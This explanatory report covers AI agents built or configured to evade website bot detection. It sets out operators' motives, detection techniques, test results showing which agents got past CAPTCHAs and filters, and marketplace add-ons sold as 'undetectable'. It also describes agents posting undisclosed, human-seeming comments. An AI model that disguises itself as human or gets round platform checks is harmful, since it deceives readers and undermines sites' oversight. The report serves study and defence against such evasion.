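# AI Agents Configured to Evade Platform Bot Detection

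## Agents, operators and the reasons for hiding automation

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicking, typing or posting, to reach a goal. People and companies use agents to shop, gather information and take part in online discussions. Many of the websites and apps they use for this restrict automated activity, and rely on bot detection, which means methods for telling automated visits and accounts from human ones. Some people who run agents configure them to evade this detection.

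Bots, or automated programs, were common on the web long before language models. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, cite industry estimates that bots produce between 30% and 50% of all web traffic, and that "bad bots" produce about 14%. These figures include search-engine crawlers and simple scripts as well as agents. Unlike older programs, an agent can follow instructions in ordinary language, handle pages its developer never saw, and write replies that fit the conversation.

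A company selling newsletter software could set an agent to find threads about email on a small-business forum and answer them at irregular intervals through the day, under the name of a made-up man. A real case from February 2026 is similar. In a post to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders, a user called Soerensen described an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude (the reader site frontpage reproduces the post). The agent browsed Hacker News, picked out posts about start-ups and email marketing, drafted comments in Soerensen's writing style and submitted them. Soerensen got a notification for each one. Some comments drew more than 20 upvotes. After a few days, another user noticed that the comments appeared exactly 45 seconds apart across different threads, and Soerensen ended the experiment.

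Four parties have a stake in a case like this. The operator is the person or company that sets up the agent and gives it its standing instructions, here Soerensen. An operator can be a marketing firm, a shopper or a reporter. The journalist Evan Ratliff, whom Scientific American interviewed, launched a start-up for a podcast and staffed it entirely with agents. The developer makes the model or the agent software. The platform is the website or app on which the agent acts. The fourth party is anyone who serves the agent or reads what it writes, such as a seller who mistakes it for a customer and answers its questions. On Hacker News, this group included the users who upvoted the comments and, according to the user who spotted the pattern, a moderator who kept replying to the agent after warnings that it was a bot.

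More than one company is often involved in developing an agent. The AI Agent Index, a survey of public information on 30 agent systems at the end of 2025, found that most run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with another company's software on top. The Index concludes that no single company in the chain bears clear responsibility. An operator's instruction to look human may therefore pass through the products of two or three firms that did not write it.

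### Automation, non-disclosure and evasion

Discussions of disguised agents often confuse automation, non-disclosure and evasion. Automation means only that software performs the actions. Non-disclosure means not saying that an agent is automated, without taking further steps to disguise it. Evasion means changing the agent's identity or behaviour to make bot detection classify it as human.

Some automated systems identify themselves to the sites they visit. OpenAI's web crawlers, as Fayolle and colleagues note, often give their names when they request a page, so a site can block them by name. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses on a user's behalf, cryptographically signs its requests so that a site can verify their origin. It was the only one of the 30 systems in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests.

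Researchers at the University of Zurich told the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit community for testing opinions, about an experiment on its members. As the researchers described it, the experiment involved non-disclosure without evasion. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they had used several accounts over some months to post AI-written comments and measure how well a language model changes people's views. They did not tell the people they were arguing with that an AI had written the comments.

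Soerensen's agent was also undisclosed, but Soerensen did not change its even 45-second gaps. Soerensen remarked that it would have been easy to correct the pattern, open a new account and start again. That would have been evasion, because its only purpose would have been to defeat the people and programs looking for bots. It is harder to say whether having the agent draft comments in Soerensen's own style was evasion. The style made the agent more convincing to readers, but someone who wanted help with writing might ask for the same thing without thinking about detection.

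Doublespeed, a start-up that sells control of large numbers of social media accounts, advertised on its website a system that "mimics natural user interaction on physical devices" so that its content would "appear human" to the platforms' algorithms, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. The devices were smartphones. Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* relays a report that a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 of them, and that the company's AI-generated accounts often promoted products without the required advertising disclosure.

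People can deceive readers without automation. Notebookcheck's *Marketing company Trap Plan gets caught boasting about astroturfing Reddit* reports that the firm boasted of placing roughly 100 "organic-style" posts and comments in Reddit gaming communities to imitate players' opinions. The article describes no use of agents. If people typed every post, rules aimed at bots would not cover the campaign, but a rule against hidden advertising would apply however the firm produced the text.

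### How agents reach a website

Every browser or bot that requests a page sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. The sender writes this line, so a bot can use the same one as an ordinary browser. Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that bots should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tried both measures on their own test sites against three simple tools that download pages. Only one tool was stopped, because it obeys robots.txt by default, while the other two never requested the file.

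A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Older versions ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures. Newer ones often show no puzzle and instead use signals such as cursor movements and browsing history to tell whether a visitor is human. Machine learning has made many of the older puzzles easy to solve, and some operators pay people to solve them for their bots.

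Sites also look at a connection's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. Rating services judge an address's reputation by whether it has a history of abuse and whether it belongs to a home or to a data centre, from which few human visitors connect. A good reputation can make a large difference. In the test by Fayolle and colleagues, the three simple tools got through a free bot filter from Cloudflare, whose services 22.7% of websites used in May 2026. The researchers attributed this to the good reputation of their university's addresses.

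Residential proxy services exploit the same weakness by routing traffic through home internet connections, so that a program in a data centre appears to be visiting from somebody's house. BrowserUse and Skyvern, two cloud-based agent products, advertise such proxies. In the same study, traffic from their ordinary cloud versions came from 35 and 34 different networks respectively, and a rating service classed only 1% to 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses, compared with 88% for ChatGPT Agent.

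Many platforms offer an official API (application programming interface), which lets approved programs read or post under set conditions. An agent can instead operate a browser: it takes a screenshot of the page, works out where to click and sends the command to the mouse. Most agents use sites that have no API this way, so operating a browser is not evasion in itself, but it can also be a way around a restriction. In January 2025 Savannah Feder, founder of the marketing start-up Astral, published a video of an agent that logs in to Reddit, searches for posts on a topic and writes a reply promoting a product. Asked why the agent did not use Reddit's API, Feder answered that Reddit and other social media sites restrict automated use of their APIs, according to Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit*. Feder added that the agent could get past CAPTCHAs.

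### Why operators hide automation

The best-documented motive is marketing. A recommendation is worth more when it seems to come from a customer with nothing to sell, and a visible bot label would destroy most of that value. Prices give some idea of the demand. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* names an agency that charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand on Reddit. Indicator found more than half a dozen firms that send sales messages on LinkedIn through rented accounts. One charges just under $3,500 a month for up to 10,000 messages and advertises 400 a day from each account, although LinkedIn's limit is reportedly 100 to 150 a week. Neither price list shows how much of the work agents do, and some of these firms may employ people to type the posts and messages.

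Chatbots draw on forum posts for their answers, so a planted comment can also reach people who never visit the forum. Marketers call attempts to influence these answers "answer engine optimisation", by analogy with search engine optimisation. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly posting in r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, in the hope that chatbots would repeat the material. At least one firm advertises automation for this kind of marketing. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* quotes RedRover, which offers "an army of agents" to publish blog articles and Reddit posts.

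Political influence campaigns need much the same things as advertisers and sometimes use the same suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that used the company's models to write comments about Philippine politics, at least thousands of which appeared on TikTok and Facebook. A minority of the generated texts were commercial marketing material, and OpenAI considered this mixture consistent with a public relations firm working for several clients. The stated aim on Facebook was to flood the comment sections. No comment that OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none.

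Other operators hide automation to get something from the site itself, rather than to persuade people. Scrapers copy content in bulk, to resell it or train models on it, and a site that recognises them can block them. Fayolle and colleagues also list ticket scalping among the abuses that agents can automate. When a seller limits each customer to a few tickets or one pair of scarce shoes, a reseller's software has to pose as many separate customers to buy more.

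Someone who asks a personal agent to compare prices or order groceries usually doesn't want to deceive anybody, but the shop may block the agent anyway. The AI Agent Index records that some browser agents are designed to bypass anti-bot systems. Their makers argue that the agent is acting for a user who would be entitled to visit the site in person. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent has tested that argument.

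The makers' argument has some merit. People already choose their own browser, and many use it to block advertisements. An agent may be the only practical way to use a site for someone who cannot use a mouse or follow a long form, and a ban on agents would then exclude that person. A large shop with its own assistant also has a commercial reason to block other assistants, whatever it says about security.

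Privacy is another reason to hide some technical details. Those that help a site recognise a bot, such as a browser's fonts and screen size, also let companies track a person across visits, and someone who masks them may only want to avoid being tracked. Security researchers also need to know whether defences work. Fayolle and colleagues instructed agents to change their behaviour when a defence blocked them, but ran these tests on sites built for the purpose, with the owner's consent and no public users.

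Most of these reasons justify using an agent, but few justify disguising one. An agent that fills in forms for a disabled user could identify itself and lose nothing, provided that the site admitted agents that did so. However, the cheapest defences stop only bots that identify themselves or obey the rules, as the test with the three download tools showed. While this remains so, disclosure puts honest operators at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. This is a real argument for better admission rules, but it does not justify planted recommendations, because readers need to know who is making them.

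### Who bears the costs

Readers bear the most serious harm. A false testimonial for a kitchen gadget wastes money, but r/biohackers covers substances that people inject, and one of its moderators, quoted in TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, asked how to prevent "actual physical harm". The damage can also spread through chatbots. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Cornell researchers could change the answers of AI search tools by adding promotional text to the end of Reddit comments. They did this in a simulation, without posting on Reddit, so the experiment shows how a chatbot responds to a planted comment it has retrieved, but not how many such comments would get past moderators. Trust suffers as well. One Hacker News user replied to Soerensen that if AI comments became indistinguishable from human ones, the answer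 would be to stop reading comments entirely.

Automated traffic raises sites' hosting bills, strains their servers and loses them advertising revenue when visitors never see an advertisement, according to Fayolle and colleagues. Digg, a link-sharing site, reported that AI agents and automated accounts had found it within hours of its beta launch, in a company blog post about layoffs quoted by Rogelberg (2026). Volunteers do much of the cleanup. Reddit's community moderators carried out more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. Reddit's position is mixed because marketers' interest in the site also brings it money. Its advertising revenue rose 64% in a year, to $762 million in the second quarter, according to EMARKETER.

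Hidden automation also harms people whom a platform mistakes for bots or shuts out along with them. The moderators of r/biohackers responded to the spam by banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement, which also stopped honest members from posting about them. One moderator told reporters that spotting fakes had become a matter of pattern recognition, and that the risk of punishing people who had done nothing malicious was "very real". Technical checks carry the same risk. The human visitors in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues passed every defence, but they were the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two ordinary computers. People with unusual browsers, shared connections or assistive software may fail these checks more often. A site that adds more CAPTCHAs to stop better agents also makes every human visitor solve them.

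## How websites tell agents from people

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) asked seven agents and a group of students to search a test shopping site for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The site recorded how each visitor's browser was set up and how the visitor used the page. A real shop can collect much the same evidence. Some comes from the network connection, before the page appears. Once the page loads, scripts can read the browser's technical properties and look for traces of software that controls it. The rest comes from how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks.

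### The network connection

The shop first receives the visitor's IP address, which does little to identify an agent that runs on the user's own computer or connects through a residential proxy.

Almost every site now encrypts its connections. To set one up, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, which differs between programs. A site can condense this list into a short code called a TLS fingerprint, after Transport Layer Security, the encryption protocol. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 such codes among the visitors to their test sites. No other visitor shared ChatGPT Agent's code, but agents that used the ordinary Chrome browser on the researchers' computers had the same codes as people using that browser. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reports the same overlap in a comparison of 12 people with bots and agents on a shopping site.

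To find out how much such evidence is worth, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled visits how to sort new ones. They usually score it by precision, recall and F1. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 visits come from agents, and that a detector flags 75 visits, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 60 out of 75, or 80%. Recall is the share of agent visits that the detector catches: 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

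F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.69

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flagged all 1,000 visits would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 only 0.18. When a classifier sorts visits into several categories, such as one for people and one for each agent, researchers often calculate an F1 for each category and average the results.

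Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the tool behind each visit. The F1 was 0.54 with IP information alone, about 0.42 with TLS fingerprints alone, and 0.79 with both. The combination separated the cloud agents perfectly. The remaining errors involved tools that ran on the researchers' own computers, where agents, older automation tools and people all used the same connections.

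### The browser fingerprint

Scripts on a web page can read many properties of the visitor's browser and computer, including fonts, screen size, time zone and number of processor cores. Cloud agents often have unusual combinations of these, because their developers run many copies on similar machines that no person sits in front of. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, reported no installed fonts.

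Fayolle and colleagues achieved an F1 score of 0.93 using browser properties alone and 0.99 after adding the network evidence. Wang and colleagues' equivalent browser-only score was 0.82. The two studies classified different sets of visitors, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The errors that lowered the score to 0.82 came from three agents: BrowserUse, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. All three ran on the researchers' computers and had those computers' fingerprints. On the Mac, their fingerprints were identical, and the classifier labelled all of them Atlas. The score therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to tell these agents apart.

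No agent in the study had the same browser fingerprint as a student. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. A classifier could have separated the two groups by recognising the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that fingerprints may overlap in practice. An agent that runs in a shopper's everyday browser would have that shopper's fingerprint.

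### Which agents got past the defences

Fayolle and colleagues also tested defences that real websites use. They built ten honeysites, sites set up to study automated visitors. Each showed a clock and a short form, and a visitor succeeded by loading the page and posting a message. One site had no protection, seven had a single type of defence each, and two had combinations. In January and February 2026 the researchers made 1,449 visits, some by hand and the rest with six agents and some older automation tools.

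Two of the defences were robots.txt and a filter that blocks bots by the names they give. Two more were CAPTCHAs. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors in the background, and Prosopo can show them a challenge. Anubis made each visitor's browser do a calculation before entering the site, which takes little computing for one visitor but a lot for someone requesting millions of pages. The last two were Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser, usually without showing a puzzle, and the company's free bot filter, which ran together with its block on known AI crawlers.

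| Agent | Single defences that stopped it |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None |
| Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model | None |
| Claude for Chrome with the Opus 4.5 model | Prosopo |
| ChatGPT Agent | Turnstile |
| BrowserUse | Prosopo |
| BrowserUse in stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Cloudflare's free filter |
| Skyvern | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo (ran out of time) |
| Crawl4AI | Prosopo, Cloudflare's free filter |
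| Crawl4AI in stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Turnstile |

Robots.txt, the name filter and Anubis did not stop any agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, got past everything, including both combinations, and so did one version of Claude for Chrome. Prosopo stopped the most agents, partly because of the agents' own rules. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo challenge in 20 attempts, citing guidelines against bypassing checks for humans, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. The models date from early 2026, and later models may be better at the challenges.

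BrowserUse and Crawl4AI both offer stealth modes meant to make detection harder. Both tools passed reCAPTCHA without these modes but failed it with them on. The main problem was inconsistency. Crawl4AI's stealth mode gave an outdated version number in the user-agent string, while another part of the same browser still reported the real version. It also responded to one routine query with a value that does not exist in the standard. Ordinary browsers rarely contradict themselves, so a site can treat conflicting answers as a sign of a bot without determining which one is true.

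One weakness of BrowserUse's stealth mode was its IP addresses. A rating service classed 98% of them as data-centre addresses, although the ordinary cloud version used residential ones. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake in the product's set-up. Stealth mode did help Crawl4AI, which got past Cloudflare's free filter only with it on.

### Traces of automation software

Most agents control a browser through an automation library, a toolkit that lets a program click, type and open pages. Several standard libraries set a flag in the browser to show that it is under automatic control, and any page can read this flag. Fayolle and colleagues could recognise the older automation tools from the flag alone. But an operator can easily change it, so a detector that depends on it will catch mainly operators who are not trying to hide.

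Missing events are harder to disguise. When a person moves a mouse to a button, the browser registers a stream of small movements, and turning the wheel produces another. An automation library can deliver a click without either. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) investigated how well these missing events reveal an agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation library, on ten web tasks, and compared them with more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and 5,000 simulated bot sessions.

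The researchers first trained four detectors to classify sessions as "human" or "bot", using training data that contained no agents. They then tested the detectors on agent sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of these sessions as human, and a more elaborate one called SAINT classified 34.5% as human. A third detector, which combined many decision trees, classified 30.0% as human, and the fourth classified none as human. The researchers think the detectors failed because an agent fits neither label. When they added "agent" as a third category and retrained, the new detectors identified every agent session in the test data in all 30 training runs.

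They then disguised the agents' mouse movements in several ways, including by replaying the recorded movements of real people. The detectors still caught all 1,274 disguised sessions, because the stream of events around each click remained incomplete. Two measurements were enough to catch every agent: how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied. A detector that used only the straightness of the pointer's path labelled every visitor an agent, so it caught every agent, but with equal numbers of people, bots and agents, its precision was 33%.

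The figures of 39.1% and 34.5% come from detectors the researchers built themselves and bot sessions they generated from statistical formulas, so they do not show how often commercial bot detection misses agents. The detectors learned what a bot looks like from the simulated sessions, so different simulations could have produced different percentages. The paper treats the percentages as independent of the simulation, which seems too strong. The fourth detector missed no agents, which also shows how much the results depend on the choice of classifier.

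The perfect scores come from one model and one automation library. The people in the recordings only moved a mouse, while the agents also typed and scrolled, so a detector might have learned to tell the tasks apart rather than the people and agents. To check, Choudhary and colleagues removed the measurements tied to typing and scrolling, and the detectors still caught every agent. The researchers did not test agents that control a computer by other means, and they expect their detector to miss them.

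### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

Wang and colleagues compared the behaviour of agents and people in the most detail. They tested BrowserUse, Claude for Chrome, Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Skyvern and Perplexity's Comet browser. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided among a keyboard purchase, a flight booking and a forum task that involved reading a thread and posting a summary. For comparison, 56 undergraduates repeated each task three times on their own computers and produced 546 trials for the analysis. A classifier that used only behaviour scored an F1 of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser fingerprints alone. A classifier that used both made no errors.

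Typing was one of the clearest differences. The table gives the average time between releasing one key and pressing the next, and the average time a key stayed down, in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Gap between keys | Time key held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typed | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Inserted long texts by software, but typed the last 20 characters | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| BrowserUse | Typed | 5.3 | 10.2 |
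| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Inserted by software, or typed when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted | n/a | n/a |

The students' typing was also much less regular, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. In the forum task, every agent had instructions to type its reply, not paste it, but only Claude for Chrome changed its method in response. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser reported it was running on a Mac, a contradiction that a site could look for.

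Corrections were less useful for telling agents from people, because students deleted characters at about the same rate as Manus and Skyvern, though probably for different reasons. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

The agents scrolled in jumps, while the students scrolled more smoothly. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the item they needed, probably because they found its position in the page's code. Agents that work from screenshots tended to move down the page in short bursts, as if to look at each part in turn. Scroll distance alone could mislead a detector, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further on average than the students. Pointer movement separated the groups more clearly, because every agent's pointer appeared at the target at the moment of the click without moving across the page.

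Behavioural evidence takes time to collect. The accuracy of the behaviour-only classifier levelled off after about three minutes, and most agents had finished their task by then. When the browser fingerprint was added, accuracy levelled off after about one minute. A shop that wants to stop an agent before checkout may therefore have to decide on incomplete evidence.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots and sent the same seven agents to the site. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, which is in the company's directory of verified bots and was probably recognised because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. The comparison does not cover Cloudflare's paid products, and it somewhat favours the researchers' own classifier,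 which had been trained on the same agents.

One of those products now collects behavioural evidence as well. In July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, which follows a visitor through a whole session instead of checking once at the start. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that it records pointer movement, the rhythm of typing (but not which keys), and whether the page is visible and selected, and that it keeps this record when the page reloads. It also compares these signals, for example by checking that keystrokes occur only while a text field is active. They argue that the body shapes human movement, for example through the arc of the wrist and a slight tremor, and that bots do not reproduce this by adding random noise. They publish no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the product works.

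Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues tested a deliberately disguised agent in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026). Released detectors classified it as human, but the timing between its actions still differed from a person's.

### How well the results apply to real websites

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the classifier had already seen the same agents do the same tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving a different task out of the training data each time. When the classifier used only behaviour, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the missing task. When it also used browser fingerprints, its F1 stayed above 0.93, but the agents were still running on the same machines as in training, an advantage a real shop would not have.

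*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tests whether an agent's clicks, scrolling and timing can identify which of 14 language models is behind it. The classifier reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 when every model used the same agent software, but its score fell almost to chance when it was trained on one agent program and tested on another. Training on both programs brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Telling an agent from a person is probably easier than telling two models apart, so the loss may be smaller for bot detection. Still, a detector trained on this year's agents could get worse whenever a developer updates its agent software, even if nobody intends to evade detection.

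The human samples are a more serious weakness. The students in the largest behavioural comparison all attended one university. Xu and Li recruited 12 people from their own institute, and Fayolle and colleagues had only 40 human visits, all their own. An ordinary online shop also has customers with old tablets, shaky hands or little experience of the web, and these samples provide little evidence of how a detector would treat them.

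The samples are also too small to show that false positives are rare. None of the four classifiers that Xu and Li tested misclassified a human visit as a bot or an agent, but the test contained only 24 human visits, by four people. A detector that wrongly flags one human visit in ten would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 24 independent visits. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their trials for testing, including about 109 human trials. Their score was perfect, but a detector with a 2% false positive rate would have about one chance in nine of making no errors on those human trials, and that rate would matter a great deal on a busy site.

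### How many people a detector would flag

Suppose, for illustration, that a shop receives 1 million visits a month, that 5% of them are automated, and that its detector catches 90% of the automated visits and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. The detector then flags 45,000 of the 50,000 automated visits and 19,000 of the 950,000 human visits. About 30% of the 64,000 flagged visits come from people.

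This share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all visits that are automated. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Automated share of 1 million visits | Automated visits caught | Human visits wrongly flagged | Human share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 82% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 57% | 513,000 | 8,600 | 2% |

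The last row uses Cloudflare's estimate that bots make roughly 57% of web requests, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026). One scraper can request thousands of pages, so the share of requests is not the share of visits, and the proportion differs from site to site. On a members' forum with few bots, most of the visitors this detector flags would be people. A forum that copied the settings of a heavily scraped shop could do a lot of harm for little benefit.

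Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of human visits the shop in the example wrongly flags from 19,000 to 950. But a more cautious detector usually misses more agents, so the site has to decide which error is worse for it.

The harm also depends on what a site does after it flags a visitor. Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation describes a monitoring mode that collects signals without acting on them, and an "armed" mode that can require a check mid-session, even from visitors who have already passed one. An extra check may delay a shopper by a few seconds. If a platform closes an account because of the same signal, the owner may lose years of messages or a source of income. Closing an account should require much stronger evidence and review by a person.

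False positives are unlikely to affect all visitors equally. In the combined classifier built by Wang and colleagues, the most important behavioural measurement was whether the visitor had pasted text, followed by the curvature of the mouse's path. Choudhary and colleagues used the absence of mouse, scroll or keyboard events as evidence. Some people who use assistive technology would produce similar patterns. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move a mouse, dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, and screen readers, which read pages aloud, let users jump from heading to heading. None of these studies measured how a detector treats such visitors, so the size of the problem is unknown.

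An average error rate could hide this problem almost completely. Suppose that people using assistive software make 1% of the human visits in the first example, and that the detector flags half of those visits. That would produce 4,750 wrong flags, a quarter of the total, while the overall false positive rate would still be 2%. Many of the people affected would then face a CAPTCHA, which may be harder for them than for other visitors. A site can reduce this risk by testing its detector with people who use assistive technology and reporting their error rate separately. It can also treat a lack of mouse movement as missing information, and let people confirm who they are another way, such as signing in to an account they have held for years.

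## Agent products and add-ons sold as undetectable

Tests of disguised agents measure how well a disguise works, but not how many products come with one. Evidence on the number of products comes mostly from surveys of published information, developers' manuals and listings in online marketplaces. A seller's promise does not show that anyone installed the product, and even a product that was installed may not have fooled a website.

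### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The most careful survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They used AI search tools to find 95 candidate products and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Each product had to work with little supervision, choose its own tools, make changes outside the conversation and adapt to different tasks. It also had to be usable by the public without programming skills, and prominent, for example with at least 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for automating office work.

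Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. To keep judgments consistent, each handled particular fields across all 30 agents, and a colleague checked each entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them gave substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents' behavior.

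For 21 of the 30 agents, the paper found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. It says that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature", which goes further than the evidence, because an agent may announce itself even if its developer has published nothing on the subject. Many of the office platforms leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent, so the same product could power both an openly labelled assistant and an undisclosed one. The figure also concerns non-disclosure rather than evasion.

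Seven agents publish both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses they connect from. The addresses let a site check that a request carrying an agent's name is genuine. At the end of 2025 Anthropic published the names of Claude's web bots but no fixed addresses. The 23 agents outside those seven are harder to verify, but not all of them are necessarily disguised.

According to Staufer and colleagues, six agents "explicitly use Chrome-like" user-agent strings and connect from home or local addresses, "mimicking human web traffic". A University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, made the stronger claim that "at least six" agents use code and addresses "designed to mimic human browsing behaviour and bypass anti-bot protections". Staufer and colleagues count six, not "at least six", and write only that browser agents "appear to be designed"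 to bypass such systems.

A company's purpose is hard to judge from technical details alone. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry describes a browser whose built-in agent sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string. The agent works inside the user's own browser, so its resemblance to a person may be a by-product of the design. According to the Index's *Comet* entry, requests from Perplexity's browser appear to come from the user's home connection, and outsiders report that its user-agent string matches Chrome's. Both companies could have added a label that sites can read, and the Index found none. But neither entry shows that the company set out to defeat bot detection.

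Browser Use, the company behind the BrowserUse agent in the tests described earlier, is a much clearer case. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry quotes the company's advertising, including "Our browser infrastructure is stealth by default" and "Bypass any captcha or anti-bot systems automatically".

The Index covers large, general-purpose products and relies on documents in English and Mandarin. It leaves out smaller tools, where stealth features may be more common. It cannot show what operators tell their agents to do, how many use a stealth feature, or whether any website was fooled. Products can also behave differently from how their documents describe them. Anthropic says that its web bots obey robots.txt and do not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, but the Index also notes that site owners have reported very heavy crawling that sometimes seemed to ignore their preferences. For 16 of the 30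 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about these matters.

### What developers write about avoiding detection

Browser Use has advertised its product as a way to bypass bot detection since at least September 2025. In *Stealth Browser Infrastructure*, Zunic (2025) announced the company's cloud browsers with the question "Want to bypass Cloudflare, or any other anti-bot protection?" and said that doing so had never been easier.

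Browser Use makes similar claims in its manuals, but the wording has changed. In what appears to be the older of two versions of *Proxies and stealth*, the company describes its browsers as "undetectable as automation" and says that its way around bot protection "works on protected sites". In the apparently newer version, it still says that it alters each browser's fingerprint so that the session looks like a real user's, and that it solves CAPTCHAs automatically. However, it warns that "Access to every site is not guaranteed" and that a site may still reject the browser or ask for verification. It also gives advice on staying hidden, explaining, for example, that one ordinary browser function is off by default because using it would make detection easier.

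The newer manual also lists residential proxies as on by default, but the stealth mode that Fayolle and colleagues tested used almost only data-centre addresses. The company may have changed the product since that test, but the difference is a good reason not to treat a manual as a record of what the software does.

Other developers also build disguise into their products. Kernel, which provides cloud browsers that programs can control, says in its documentation that "Anti-detection is the platform default". An operator who chooses such a product for its price or convenience may run a disguised agent without deciding to. Using the product is therefore weak evidence that an operator meant to deceive anyone, though the documentation is much stronger evidence of what the developer intended.

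### Stealth add-ons in public marketplaces

Operators can also add features for evading bot detection to an agent that lacks them. OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", which are written instructions, sometimes with program files attached. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, offers skills from many outside publishers.

The publisher of *freeman-browser*, an add-on on ClawHub, promises a disguise "so websites never detect it's a bot". The publisher lists Instagram, LinkedIn, X, TikTok and Reddit among the sites it is for, and recommends using it for every web task, even checking prices. An agent that followed this advice would disguise itself even when its operator had not asked it to.

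郭立lee's *Agent Browser Stealth* offers "Stealth-first browser automation" for websites with bot protection. ClawHub's *Scrapling Web Scraping* add-on copies data from websites, and its publisher advertises it as "Zero-bot-detection".

SkillsMP, another marketplace, lists an add-on called *browser-use*, whose description recommends it to users who want to "warm up social accounts, bypass anti-bot protection". Warming up an account means using it in ordinary-looking ways for a while before using it for promotion or spam, so that it does not stand out as new. The add-on has the same name as Browser Use's product but apparently comes from a different publisher.

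These are all sellers' claims. The listings include no independent tests showing that an agent with the add-on can post on Reddit or Instagram for any length of time without being detected.

### What the security ratings measure

ClawHub's security audit rated freeman-browser "Malicious" and flagged Agent Browser Stealth as suspicious. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that the audit helps people decide whether an add-on is safe enough to install, so these ratings are not verdicts on the disguise. The audit mainly checks whether an add-on's contents and the access it requests match its description. For example, a calendar tool that also copied passwords should fail.

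The listings give no reasons for the first two ratings, but the Scrapling add-on's listing has more detail. ClawHub rated the add-on "Suspicious" with medium confidence, while VirusTotal, an outside malware-scanning service, rated it "Benign". ClawHub's scanner found the stealth mode consistent with the add-on's stated purpose, but it flagged, among other things, instructions to install further software.

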